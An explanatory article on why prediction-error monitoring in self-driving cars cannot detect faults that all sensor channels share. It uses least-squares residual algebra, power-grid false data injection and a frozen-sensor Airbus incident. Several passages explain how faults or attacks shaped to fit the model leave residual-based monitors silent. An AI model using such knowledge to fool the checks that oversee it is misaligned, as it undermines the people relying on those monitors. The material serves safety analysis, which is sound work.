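# Systematic perception faults that prediction-error monitoring cannot see

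## Prediction-error monitoring and the two kinds of perception fault

Prediction-error monitoring lets an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, check its own perception while it is running. The system keeps an internal record of its surroundings, called a world model, and uses it to predict what its sensors will report next. It treats a large difference between the prediction and the report as a warning. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) proposed the method as a basis for safety arguments and illustrated its main weakness with an imagined self-driving car that cannot detect red cars.

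A self-driving car's perception software may fail to list a red car on the road ahead, even though the red car's pixels are in the camera image. The system builds its world model from such lists, so the model doesn't include the red car either. The system then uses the model to predict the next list. If the software misses the red car again, the prediction matches the new list. The prediction error (the difference between the two) is close to zero, and the system treats the match as evidence that its model is right. This repeats with each camera frame until the self-driving car hits the red car or something else reveals the mistake.

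### From sensor data to a world model

An autonomous system has two main parts. Perception builds the world model, and action uses it to plan and carry out movements. For a car, the model is something like an annotated map of the surroundings. It usually lists the detected objects, with the position, size, speed, type and probable intention of each. It may also include an occupancy grid, which is an overhead map divided into squares, each with a probability that something is there.

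The camera images go to two programs at once. An object detector picks out vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals, while a localizer works out where the car itself is. An object tracker then links each detected object to its earlier positions and predicts its path, and a fusion program places everything in one set of coordinates. The object detector is usually a convolutional neural network. Developers train it on a vast number of images in which people have marked the objects, adjusting its internal weights until its output matches the marks. Because developers don't write explicit rules for what a car looks like, no one can tell from reading the program which cars it will miss.

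Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar can each have their own detector. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 had separate software for cameras, radar and lidar, and a tracker that merged the results. Radar detected the woman, who was crossing the road with a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact and labelled her a vehicle. Lidar then labelled her "other", then a vehicle, then switched between the two, and then labelled her a bicycle, unknown and a bicycle again. Each time the label changed, the tracker stopped using her earlier positions, so it never established a path for her. Jha and colleagues used this crash to argue that a system should give its world model more weight and be cautious about letting one sensor reading overturn what the model has accumulated.

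Checking the model in traffic is hard because the car has no ground truth, a list of what is really on the road. Developers have one when they test on labelled recordings or in a simulator. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, contrast perception monitoring with ordinary run-time checking, where a monitor can often read the state it is supposed to check. A running system cannot directly observe that an object detector has missed an object, reported one that does not exist, or got an object's type or size wrong. It has to look for indirect signs by comparing one sensor with another, comparing successive outputs, testing the outputs against knowledge such as the laws of motion, or inspecting the network's internal activity. Different research communities have developed these monitors, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring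 Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the result as partial coverage of the risks.

### Predict, compare, update or investigate

Prediction-error monitoring combines two of those indirect checks, comparison over time and comparison between sensors, in a single loop. It resembles predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses its errors to correct itself.

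At start-up the system has no model to predict from, so it interprets its first frames in the ordinary way, from image to objects. After that it reasons from the model to the sensors. It moves the objects in the model forward by one time step and predicts what each sensor should report. It then computes the difference between the prediction and what the sensor actually reports.

If the difference is small, the system assumes the world is developing as expected and shifts the model slightly towards the report. The system can also use small errors to choose between possibilities. If a distant shape might be a bicycle or a pedestrian, the system can maintain a model of each. Bicycles mostly move with the traffic and pedestrians mostly across it, so after some frames one model will have smaller errors, and the system keeps that one.

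A large difference counts as a surprise. The sensor may have failed, the software may have misread the data, the model may have been wrong, or a pedestrian may have stepped into the road. A second, slower layer of software uses general knowledge to try to identify the cause. Jha and colleagues describe a van with a picture of a bicycle on its rear doors. From a distance, the detector labels it a van. Closer up, the detector picks out the picture and reports a bicycle, which contradicts the prediction. If the road is a freeway that bicycles may not use, the slower layer can infer that the object is still a van. In other cases, it may ignore a sensor for a while, revise the model, or change the car's situation, for instance by moving into the shade of a truck when the sun dazzles the cameras.

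The loop has a close relative in control engineering, the Kalman filter, which tracks quantities such as position and speed from noisy measurements. A Kalman filter keeps an estimate of each quantity and of how accurate that estimate is. It predicts the next value, takes a measurement and corrects itself by a fraction of the difference. In the simplest case:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

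The gain lies between 0 and 1, and it is small when the prediction is more reliable than the sensor. If the filter predicts that the car ahead is 20 metres away, the radar measures 21 metres and the gain is 0.25, the new estimate is 20.25 metres. The 2020 proposal extends this idea from a set of numbers to a model that also includes the types and intentions of objects. Like the filter, the extended model can only correct estimates it already has, so it has nothing to correct for a car that no measurement ever put on the list.

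### Why its authors wanted it

Developers of self-driving cars have few good ways to show that a car's perception is safe. Test driving alone would take too long, since it would require between hundreds of millions and tens of billions of miles, according to studies cited by Jha and colleagues. Neural networks are also fragile, and changing a few pixels can make a correct answer wrong. Combining several networks improves the average result but gives no reason to think that they will fail at different times.

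Actions are easier to check, because conventional software can test whether a planned manoeuvre is safe if it has a world model to test it against. A monitor could build its own crude model from simple sensors, but it might then interfere with the main system. For example, if the main system swings out to give a cyclist room, a simple lane-keeping function might steer the car back towards the cyclist. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* favours a monitor that uses the main system's model, or one built from much the same sensors and software. This approach requires establishing that a machine-learned model is accurate, and prediction error provides a continuous measure of that accuracy. The slides of a later talk with the same title (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2022) present prediction error as a single method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, deliberate attacks, inaccurate models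 and unexpected events.

The model has to be "safely approximate" rather than exact, meaning that any action that is safe in the model must also be safe in the world. The reverse need not hold, so a model with a non-existent car in the next lane is acceptable even though it may rule out a harmless lane change. A model that omits a red car fails the requirement, because driving straight on is safe in the model but may be fatal on the road.

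### Local, systematic and correlated faults

A local fault is a misreading that is limited to a short time or a small set of inputs and does not appear in neighbouring frames or other sensors. The monitor is well suited to detecting these faults. Suppose a blue car is 30 metres ahead, the gap is closing at 2 metres per second, and the camera delivers ten frames a second. The system predicts that the car will be 29.8 metres away in the next frame, but the detector misses it in that frame, perhaps because of a reflection. The error is large because the prediction contains a car and the detector's report does not.

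Jha and colleagues would have the system rely on continuity, since cars do not vanish in a tenth of a second. It keeps the blue car in the model at 29.8 metres and predicts 29.6 metres for the next frame. If radar covers the same stretch of road, the system can also trust the radar for the moment. The next camera report contains a car at about 29.6 metres, so the error shrinks and the system needs to do nothing more. If the car had stayed missing for more than a few frames, or if several sensors' readings had differed from their predictions at once, the slower layer would have taken over. This all works only because the blue car was in the model before the detector missed it.

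A systematic fault is a misreading that recurs whenever a certain kind of input appears. Jha and colleagues use the term "systemic" instead, for faults that cover a significant region of the possible inputs and last for significant periods. Examples include blindness to red cars, a sensor placing everything ten feet too far to the left, and software misreading stop signs.

Correlated faults are faults that occur together more often than independent faults would. They are easy to confuse with systematic faults, which link the errors in successive frames but not necessarily the errors of different channels. (A channel is one path from a sensor to an interpretation, including the software.) Suppose that only the camera channel is blind to red cars. Radar does not register colour, so the radar channel keeps reporting cars where the model has none. The camera's fault is systematic, but it still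 produces a large error that the monitor can use. The error disappears only if the radar channel misses the same cars, which would happen regularly only if the two channels' faults had a common cause. For instance, the developers might have trained the radar software on labels taken from the camera's output. Faults can also be correlated but local, as when spray from a truck blocks the camera and the lidar for half a second.

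Even a working radar channel might not get the red car into the model. The model doesn't include the car because the camera can't see it, so the radar's correct reading produces a prediction error. The 2020 paper treats a large error from one sensor, or a group of similar ones, as a probable glitch that the system can ignore for a while. The car would then enter the model only if the error lasted long enough to reach the slower layer and that layer accepted the radar's reading.

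A second channel is therefore most useful if it fails independently of the first. Jha and colleagues thought such independence was plausible for sensors that rely on different physical phenomena, but doubted it for several programs that interpret the same sensor's data. They assumed independence where they needed it, without measuring it.

### What the 2020 proposal claimed, and what followed

Jha and colleagues raised the red-car problem themselves. Their safety argument starts from the claim that small prediction errors guarantee a safely approximate model, and they named systematic misperception as the primary hazard to that claim. Under their proposal, developers must exclude systematic faults before release, and the monitor handles local faults and real surprises on the road. They suggested tests in simulation for excluding the systematic faults. In the 2022 slides they wrote that the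 loop verifies the model "assuming sensor interpretation faults are independent, rare, and localized". *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022), a paper on image classification from outside the group, divides the proposal into the same two tasks, guarding against systematic misperceptions that cause no surprise and handling surprise safely.

The paper also notes that an object the detector fails to recognise can still cause a prediction error. In June 2020 a Tesla in Taiwan crashed into an overturned truck. A detector may not recognise such a truck, but the truck still hides vehicles that the system had been tracking, and their disappearance is a large prediction error. This helps only when the missed object blocks the view of something in the model, so it would not expose a missed red car on an otherwise empty road.

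Jha and colleagues described their paper as purely conceptual, with no mathematics or case study. They wrote that the mathematics was well known in other fields and that they were working on a case study. The paper therefore has no measurements of how often such a monitor detects or misses a fault.

Roy, Cobb, Jha and colleagues later reported experiments in *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (2022). Their monitor has two layers. The first compares the network's internal response to an image with its responses to the training images, and flags the image if the distance is unusually large. The second arranges the objects in a scene as a graph and estimates how probable each label is, given the labels, sizes and positions of the neighbouring objects. They tested the second layer on a collection that included 106,060 generated images of familiar objects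 in odd surroundings. It scored 0.980, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, while a version without the contextual part scored 0.589. This is a strong result, but it concerns objects that are already in the graph. If the detector never reports an object, the graph has no node for it, so the second layer has no label to check.

Much the same applies to the street scenes in *Building Trustworthy, Resilient and Interpretable AI*, Jha's slides on the group's system Trinity. When objects were half hidden, an ordinary network labelled 2.36% of bicycles correctly, while Trinity, which also uses the surrounding objects, labelled 31.36% correctly. Both programs were given boxes marking where the objects were, so the test measured only naming and could not show whether either program would have found the objects. By 2025 the group had moved on to a different design. *Semantic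 Verification of Foundation Models* (Jha, 2025) describes a committee of models that exchange their inferences, and assurance comes from checking that these are consistent. A committee whose members all miss red cars would also pass this check.

Rushby has since weakened the claim. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby keep the predictive loop, the slower second layer and the idea of surprise. They still find the arrangement attractive, but now say it justifies only "modest confidence", which is too little to make a car dependable. Its role is to keep dangerous situations rare enough that a conventionally engineered emergency backup is seldom needed, and the safety case depends on that backup. In a companion paper, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they treat assured perception, possibly based on predictive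 processing, as a longer-term challenge.

Bloomfield and Rushby are also more sceptical about independence in the revised report. They see no feasible way to validate that diverse perception systems fail independently, though developers can gain modest confidence that they do and can look for signs that they don't. They also see no strong reason to believe in independence, because some scenes are hard to interpret and every component may fail on them together. They add that if perception misses a pedestrian, software that checks the car's actions using the same world model gives no protection, because the pedestrian is absent from that model. Safety then depends entirely on the emergency backup.

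## Why a shared misreading produces no error signal

A prediction error measures how well a set of readings fits together. If one mistake shifts all the readings in a compatible way, the prediction error stays at zero however large the mistake is. Electric power grids provide a clear mathematical example. Meters measure voltages and power flows around a grid, and a program estimates which state of the grid best fits the readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that false readings can change the program's estimate by any amount without making the fit worse. They studied attackers who tamper with meters, but the algebra is the same for accidental errors.

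### The residual and what cancels out of it

In the simplest case, the readings depend linearly on the quantities that the system wants to know:

z = Hx + a

Here x is a list of n unknown quantities, such as the distance and speed of the car ahead, and z is a list of m sensor readings. Because m is larger than n, the system can check the readings against each other. H is a matrix, a table of fixed numbers with m rows and n columns, that converts the quantities into the readings perfect sensors would give. The fault, a, lists the error in each reading, with a zero for each healthy sensor. Random noise comes in later.

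The system knows z and H but not x or a. The method of least squares picks the estimate x̂ whose predicted readings, Hx̂, have the smallest total squared difference from the actual ones. The solution is

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns, and ⁻¹ is the matrix counterpart of dividing. The residual r is the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain:

r = z − Hx̂ = (I − H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ)z

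I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. Grid operators conclude that some readings are bad if the size of r exceeds a threshold.

Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, write S for the matrix in the large brackets. Multiplying S by H gives H − H(HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀH, which is H − H, or zero. The true quantities therefore drop out of the residual, and only the fault remains:

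r = S(Hx + a) = Sa

This cancellation makes the residual useful, since it stays at zero as the car ahead moves and becomes nonzero only when something is wrong. But it also removes from the residual every fault of the form a = Hc, where c is any list of n numbers. Such a fault shifts the estimate from x to x + c while the residual stays at SHc = 0. The faulty readings are identical to those healthy sensors would give if the true state were x + c.

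An attacker can calculate such a fault from H. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that altering ten meters was usually enough to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. Accidental errors are unlikely to form the required pattern in a grid, where each meter measures something different. They are much more likely to form it when several sensors measure the same thing, because the pattern is then an equal error in each sensor, which a single cause can produce.

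### Three sensors and one distance

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a car 20 metres ahead. That distance is the only unknown, and H is a column of three ones. The least-squares estimate is the average of the readings, and each sensor's residual is its reading minus that average.

| Fault (metres) | Readings | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 23, 20, 20 | 21 | (2, −1, −1) |
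| (3, 3, 3) | 23, 23, 23 | 23 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (3, 3, 0) | 23, 23, 20 | 22 | (1, 1, −2) |

Suppose an estimate is the average of three sensor readings. If one sensor reads 3 metres too far, the estimate is off by 1 metre and the faulty sensor has the largest residual. If all three read 3 metres too far, the estimate is off by 3 metres and there is no residual.

Suppose three sensors measure a true value of 20, and a shared fault makes two of them read 23. The average is 22, so the healthy sensor has the largest residual. The squared residuals add up to 6, just as they do when only one sensor is faulty, so the alarm is equally strong, but the estimate is off by 2 instead of 1. Liu and colleagues describe a standard procedure that discards the reading with the largest residual, fits the rest again, and repeats this until the test passes. With one faulty sensor, the procedure discards the 23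 and arrives at the correct 20. With two, it discards the 20 and arrives at 23, which increases the error to 3 and leaves a residual of zero, so the test no longer detects the fault.

Power engineers already knew that related errors could make a good meter look faulty, and they had developed more elaborate ways to identify the bad readings. Liu and colleagues pointed out that all of these methods still use the size of the residual to decide whether any readings are bad. A fault of the form Hc passes that test, so the methods never go on to look for the bad readings.

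### Two frozen sensors on an Airbus A321

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board encountered the two-against-one case over northern Spain. The aircraft has three vanes that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall, so the flight computers push the nose down when the measured angle passes a limit. The computers also compare each vane's value with the average of all three and reject any that is too far from it. As long as vanes 1 and 2 pass this check, the computers use only those two.

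The German accident investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015) gives the sequence of events. About eight minutes after take-off, at an outside temperature of −35°C, vanes 1 and 2 froze within about a minute of each other, at roughly 4.5 degrees. Each presumably froze at an angle that was correct at the time, so there was no sudden jump to notice. But the limit on the angle falls as the aircraft flies faster, and it had dropped to 4.2 degrees by the time the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, some seven minutes later. The computers calculated that the angle was too large and pushed the nose down, against the co-pilot's commands, until the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. A minute into the descent, they rejected the data from vane 3, the only one still working.

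The captain levelled off about 4,000 feet lower by pulling the control stick all the way back, and had to keep pulling to hold the altitude. The aircraft's fault display listed vane 3. The crew switched off the unit that processed its data, saw no change and switched it back on. Technicians on the ground, who had received all three vanes' values by data link, suspected that the other two vanes had frozen. Almost an hour after the descent, the crew switched off the unit for vane 2, and the aircraft then flew level without the constant pull. The manufacturer later examined the vanes and found no damage or dirt that would explain the blockage.

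*Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015), issued by the European aviation regulator EASA, warned that, in the worst case, even pulling the stick fully back might not stop such a descent. It ordered airlines to replace vanes 1 and 2 on aircraft with this make of sensor, which appeared more vulnerable to bad weather than a newer type. In November 2008, vanes 1 and 2 of an Airbus A320 had frozen near Perpignan because water had entered them during a rinse three days earlier, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The aircraft crashed, killing all seven people on board.

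Replacing a vulnerable sensor makes one cause of shared faults rarer but doesn't change what the comparison can detect. In *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors*, Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2024) list other causes that can affect several sensors at once, including lightning, damage to the aircraft's nose and covers that maintenance workers forget to remove. They add that there may be others nobody has identified. EASA commissioned a research project, NADIR, on faults that affect several air sensors consistently and so get past existing cross-checks. Airbus carried it out with Delft University of Technology. The contract ran from November 2022 to November 2024, according to EASA's project leaflet, *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems*. The work evidently took longer, because EASA's *NADIR Final dissemination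 event* gave 27 May 2026 as the date for presenting the final results.

### Ten frames without a detection

The same algebra applies when sensors miss an object. Let x be 1 if a given map square contains a car and 0 otherwise, and let the three readings be the camera, lidar and radar reports for that square. If a car is present, healthy channels report (1, 1, 1). If only the camera misses it, the reports are (0, 1, 1) and the residual is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3). If all three miss it, the fault is (−1, −1, −1), which is Hc with c = −1. The estimate and the residual are then both 0, because three empty reports exactly fit an empty square.

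The same reasoning applies if the three readings are successive frames from one camera. A local fault leaves a residual because the frame it spoils disagrees with the others. If the fault is systematic, every frame is wrong in the same way and there is no residual. Taking more frames helps only to the extent that the misses in different frames are independent.

Two hypothetical detectors can each miss 10% of the objects in any one frame but differ greatly in how often they miss the same object repeatedly. Detector A's misses are independent from frame to frame, so its chance of missing an object ten times in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. Detector B never detects 1% of the objects, say the red cars, and misses each of the others independently in about 9.1% of frames, for the same 10% overall. Its chance of missing an object ten times in a row is about 10⁻², which is 100 million times higher. A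 test that scores each frame separately would not distinguish the two detectors.

The object tracker has to turn this silence into a belief. Suppose that it starts with a 10% probability that there is an object in some stretch of road, and that the detectors never report objects that do not exist. By Bayes' rule, its belief after k silent frames should be

0.1 × M / (0.1 × M + 0.9)

where M is the probability that the detector misses a real object k times in a row. For detector A, M is 0.1ᵏ. A tracker that assumes independent misses will use the same value for detector B, with these results:

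| Silent frames | Belief that an object is there, assuming independence | Correct belief for detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 1 in 91 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 901 | 1 in 496 |
| 3 | 1 in 9,001 | 1 in 839 |
| 10 | 1 in 90 billion | 1 in 901 |

After ten frames, the tracker's belief is about 10⁻¹¹ when it should be about 10⁻³. The correct belief hardly changes after the third frame, because by then almost every object still undetected is one that detector B will never see. Ten silent frames from detector B, or even a thousand, provide no more evidence than two from detector A.

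The false confidence also affects how the system responds to good evidence. If the radar now reports an object, and such a report is 1,000 times more likely when an object is really there, the correct probability of an object rises from 1 in 901 to slightly more than one half, which is ample reason to brake. The tracker that assumed independence raises its estimate from 1 in 90 billion to only 1 in 90 million, so it would reject the radar report as a glitch. The figures are invented, but whenever the detector never sees some class of objects, repeated failures to detect anything can't push the correct probability below a certain level, and a tracker that assumes independence will go below it.

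### What disagreement can and cannot measure

The three-sensor example can be stated more generally, and a recent paper on a quite different problem does so. Developers often use several language models as judges to score the answers of another model, and take the average score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, asked what the judges' disagreement reveals about the error in that average. They split the errors into the part that all the judges share, which moves the average, and the deviations from the average. The matrix that extracts the deviations from J scores is

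P = I − (1/J)11ᵀ

where **1** stands for a column of J ones. For three judges, P is identical to the matrix S for three sensors measuring one distance.

In their simplest model, each judge's error is the sum of a shared error and an independent error of its own. If V is the variance (the average squared size) of each kind of error, then

variance of the error in the average = V(shared) + V(own)/J

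expected disagreement = V(own) × (J − 1)/J

The shared error does not appear in the second formula. If the three distance sensors have individual errors of typically 1 metre, their expected disagreement is 0.67 with or without a shared error. Their average is typically wrong by 0.6 metres without a shared error, and by 3.1 metres with a shared error of typically 3 metres. Adding sensors barely reduces this error, which would still be about 3 metres with 100 of them.

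Sensors with large individual errors may disagree widely and still have an accurate average, so high disagreement is not a reliable warning either.

Afrin and Shihab proved that no calculation on the readings alone can find the shared error. If all three sensors read 20 metres, the car may be 20 metres away and the sensors correct, or it may be 17 metres away and every sensor off by 3 metres. The readings are the same in both cases, so any calculation that uses only the readings must give the same answer. Liu and colleagues had shown that one family of tests fails, but this argument covers every possible test, including a neural network trained to judge whether the channels' outputs look right. Telling the two cases apart requires either information from outside the readings or an extra assumption about how the errors behave.

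### The need for an outside anchor

Afrin and Shihab call such an outside source of information an anchor. Before release, developers can use labelled recordings as the anchor. On the road, it might be a sensor that works on a different physical principle, or the traces that an unseen object leaves in other data. An extra assumption can sometimes replace an anchor. For example, the two frozen vanes on the A321 gave matching readings, but those readings stayed constant for about an hour and a half, whereas a working vane's readings vary in moving air.

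Aircraft engineers mostly check air sensors against measurements based on different physics. They can calculate the expected angle of attack or airspeed from accelerometers, gyroscopes and satellite navigation, without using the air sensors. About 80% of the more than 40 papers that Lopes and colleagues reviewed calculate some kind of "virtual sensor". In a Delft thesis, *An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures*, Porcescu (2026) ran three such estimators side by side and tested them in an Airbus simulator on faults that Airbus had specified, including simultaneous blockages and freezes. The estimators recovered the true airspeed and angle of attack even when every physical sensor was faulty, each in a different way.

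An anchor can also miss faults. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) uses inertial sensors to catch simultaneous faults in the angle-of-attack vanes, but faults in airspeed readings are harder to detect. Wind and sensor faults affect these readings in the same way, so a method that perfectly ignored wind would also ignore every such fault, while one that responds to wind may raise false alarms in a storm. Goupil (2026), in *Robustness Cases*, therefore lists fault-free conditions in which NADIR's new monitors must not raise an alarm, including flight close to a stall, long steady cruises and winds reconstructed from four real incidents.

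An anchor rules out all silent faults only if its trusted sensors can determine the whole state without help from the others. Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2018), in *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, analyzed a test grid with 14 nodes and 17 meters. The smallest silent fault involved two meters. Protecting three meters from error ruled out silent faults of that size, but ruling out all silent faults required protecting 13, because the grid has 13 unknown voltage angles. If three sensors measure one distance, one trusted sensor is enough. A car's world model has an unknown for every place where an object might be, so a trustworthy radar that looks straight ahead does not protect against misreading a pedestrian stepping out from the side.

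Random errors in a reference measurement look exactly like a shared fault, because they make every channel appear wrong by the same amount at the same moment. Afrin and Shihab showed that the variance of these errors adds to the apparent shared variance. Their remedy is to use two references with independent errors and count only the error that appears against both. They consider this most credible when the references work by different mechanisms. A reference that makes the same mistakes as the channels has the opposite effect and hides a shared fault. For example, if every channel misses red cars, labels from a detector that also misses them would not reveal the problem.

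Finally, the system needs a hypothesis that the anchor's evidence can update. The tracker in the last example allowed for an object it had not seen, so giving it the right miss probabilities was enough to correct its belief. Many trackers create an entry only after a detection. Such a tracker has no hypothesis for an object that no channel has reported, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a zero probability whatever the evidence. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about world models in general. Better calibration, which means bringing a model's stated probabilities into line with observed frequencies, cannot recover a hazard outside the possibilities the model represents. The paper proposes that world models should signal where their own assumptions stop holding, but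 it does not test whether a model can do this.

### Noise, sudden faults, partial blindness and curved models

Random sensor noise does not make a shared fault easier to detect. With random errors e, the residual becomes S(e + a), and for a fault of the form Hc this reduces to Se, the same residual healthy sensors would give. If the threshold produces a false alarm 5% of the time, the alarm rate is still 5% with the shared fault, whatever the fault's size.

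Faults that are only roughly shared can also go undetected, because the alarm threshold has to be high enough to tolerate noise. For three distance sensors with typical random errors of 1 metre, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 5.99 for the sum of the squared residuals. A fault that shifts the three readings by 3, 3 and 2 metres adds only 0.67 to that sum on average, so it will usually go undetected and leave the estimate off by about 2.7 metres.

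A shared fault is easier to notice if it starts suddenly while the system is already tracking something, because the model's prediction is still based on readings from before the fault. If a Kalman filter with a gain of 0.25 is tracking a car at a constant 20 metres and all the readings jump to 23, the first prediction error is 3 metres, which is a clear warning. But the filter then corrects towards the faulty readings, so the next errors are 2.25 and 1.69 metres, and after ten corrections the error is below 0.2 metres. If the readings instead drift by 0.1 metres per frame, the prediction error never exceeds 0.4 metres, although the readings are 3 metres out after thirty frames.

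Something similar happens when a tracked pedestrian walks into deep shade and every channel loses her. The prediction error is large at first, and the system has a few frames to infer that she is still there. If it instead treats her as gone and deletes her from the model, its predictions match the channels' reports again and the error disappears.

Few blind spots are total, so a detector may occasionally report an object it usually misses. If it reports the object in 10% of frames, there is a 65% chance of at least one report in ten frames. Each report produces an error because the system's model has no object there. Whether this helps depends on what the system does with isolated reports. A tracker that waits for three detections in a row before creating an entry would create one in only about 0.7% of ten-frame stretches and discard the other reports as glitches. Blindness can also depend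 on distance. A detector that recognises red cars only within 15 metres will eventually produce an error, but at 50 kilometres per hour that leaves about one second before impact.

The derivation assumed that readings depend linearly on the unknown quantities, but in cameras, radars and real power grids they do not. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) replaces the condition a = Hc with a geometric one. The sets of readings that the physics allows form a curved surface, and the residual measures how far the actual readings are from it, so a fault that moves the readings along the surface leaves the residual unchanged. An attacker who relies on a linear approximation moves the readings in a straight line, and they will leave the surface if the change is big enough. Even so, when Teixeira and colleagues tried such attacks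 on commercial control-centre software with a full nonlinear model, the software failed to detect very large changes.

The curvature offers even less protection against a missed object. If every channel leaves out the red car, the readings match those of a road without it, which lie on the surface however curved it is. The readings leave the surface only if the omission is incomplete. For example, if every channel left out the overturned truck in Taiwan, the truck would still hide the vehicles behind it.

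## Listing the systematic faults a system could have

The people who build or assess a system have to list its possible systematic faults themselves, because prediction error doesn't reveal faults that every channel shares. They can classify faults by their effect on the world model (a missing or invented object, a wrong measurement, or a wrong label) and by their cause, such as an ageing laser or a rule in the tracking software. Three effects and six kinds of cause make 18 combinations. For each one, they can check whether the system could have such a fault and whether the monitor would detect it.

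### What goes wrong: existence, measurement and identification

Jha and colleagues call the three effects existence, measurement and identification. An existence fault leaves an object out of the world model or adds one that isn't there. Omissions are usually worse, because a falsely detected car mostly makes the system more cautious.

In a measurement fault, the model contains the object, but with the wrong position, size or speed. One of the 2020 paper's examples is a sensor that places everything 10 feet (about 3 metres) too far to the left. That is nearly the width of a traffic lane, so a car stopped directly ahead could appear in the next lane in the model.

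Whether the prediction error reveals this offset depends on how the self-driving car moves. On a straight road, a parked car is reported 3 metres too far left in every frame, so the predictions match the reports. But the offset is fixed relative to the self-driving car, so it turns with the car. If the self-driving car is heading north, the parked car seems to be 3 metres west of its true position. After a left turn, it seems to be 3 metres south. Its apparent position has shifted by more than 4 metres. If the turn takes five seconds at ten frames a second, the shift is only about 0.1 metres per frame, and a tracker may estimate that the parked car is moving at about 1 metre per second.

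Another example is software that draws bounding boxes, the rectangles around objects, 10% too small. If it estimates distance from how large a car appears in the camera image, its distances are 11% too large, and so are its estimates of how fast gaps are closing. At 20 metres per second, approaching a car that is doing 15, it calculates that the gap is closing at 5.6 metres per second instead of 5, and that the other car is therefore doing 14.4, which is plausible. A signpost would expose the fault, because the gap to it would seem to close at 22.2 metres per second while the speed measured at the wheels is 20. Software that treats signposts as stationary would find the same discrepancy in every frame.

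An identification fault gives an object the wrong label, as when software misreads stop signs. The monitor misses this fault because a stop sign stands still whatever its label is and gets the same wrong label in the next frame. A wrong label on a moving object can cause prediction error because the label affects where the system predicts the object will go. If the software labels a pedestrian as a vehicle, it predicts that she will travel along the lane, and each step she takes across the lane adds to the prediction error.

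### Where faults arise

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists faults in the sensors, the first part of the chain. It covers cameras, lidar and radar, and sorts the faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, the sensor's built-in software, and combinations of these. For each fault, it gives the mechanism, the symptom and the part of the sensor involved.

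Many of these faults follow from sensor physics. A lidar's laser weakens with age, which shortens the sensor's range. Very dark surfaces absorb laser light and return little or no echo, and the ground can disappear from lidar data when the asphalt is wet. Radar waves that bounce off reflective surroundings can produce "ghost" objects. Mud or insects on a sensor's window can create a blind spot. Radar hardware faults are less well documented than the others, and most research on lidar and cameras concerns weather, so any list compiled from the literature is likely to have gaps.

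Some faults occur in sensors that are working as designed. A lidar may receive no echo from a black car, for example, and a search for defective parts wouldn't find the problem. The international safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems whose design is inadequate for the situation. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both kinds of problem.

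Calibration settings specify each sensor's position, its direction and how to convert its raw signals. Vibration and heat can slowly make these settings wrong. Timing errors have similar effects. If a system moving at 20 metres per second treats a lidar scan as current when it is a tenth of a second old, every stationary object ahead seems 2 metres farther away than it is.

The list from Possenti and colleagues covers only software that runs before the neural network, so it has no entry for blindness to red cars. A developer who used it as a complete checklist would overlook missed classes altogether.

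Missed classes mostly come from the training data and the set of labels. If the training images contain few red cars, or the people labeling them skipped some, the network may learn to treat red cars as background. A detector also can't report a kind of object that its developers never gave a label. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the test car in the 2018 Uber crash had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". An unusual object may get the nearest wrong label or "other", in which case the car's response depends on how the rest of the software treats that label.

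That software consists largely of rules, which are a further source of faults. Tracking and fusion rules determine when a detection becomes an object in the model, which sensor takes precedence, and when to drop an object. Other rules determine which objects to treat as harmless, because a car can't brake for every leaf and plastic bag. An object wrongly treated as harmless is as dangerous as one the system never detected. Developers can read these rules, unlike a network's weights, so this part of the list should be the easiest to complete.

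Finally, people can deliberately alter or disguise objects so that a detector misses or misreads them.

### Which faults the prediction error shows

In every row of the table below except the first, the assumption is that all channels covering the same area share the fault. "Only at onset" means that prediction error appears when the fault begins, then fades as the model adapts.

| Fault | Effect | Origin | Does the prediction error show it? | Why |
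|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera never reports red cars, but radar does | Existence | Training data | Always | Radar keeps reporting a car that the model lacks |
| No channel ever reports red cars | Existence | Training data | Never | The model, predictions and reports all lack the car |
| Glare hides a car that the system is tracking | Existence | Sensor physics | Only at onset | The error ends when the tracker deletes the car |
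| Lidar range shrinks as the laser ages | Existence | Sensor physics | Never | Objects enter the model a little later each month |
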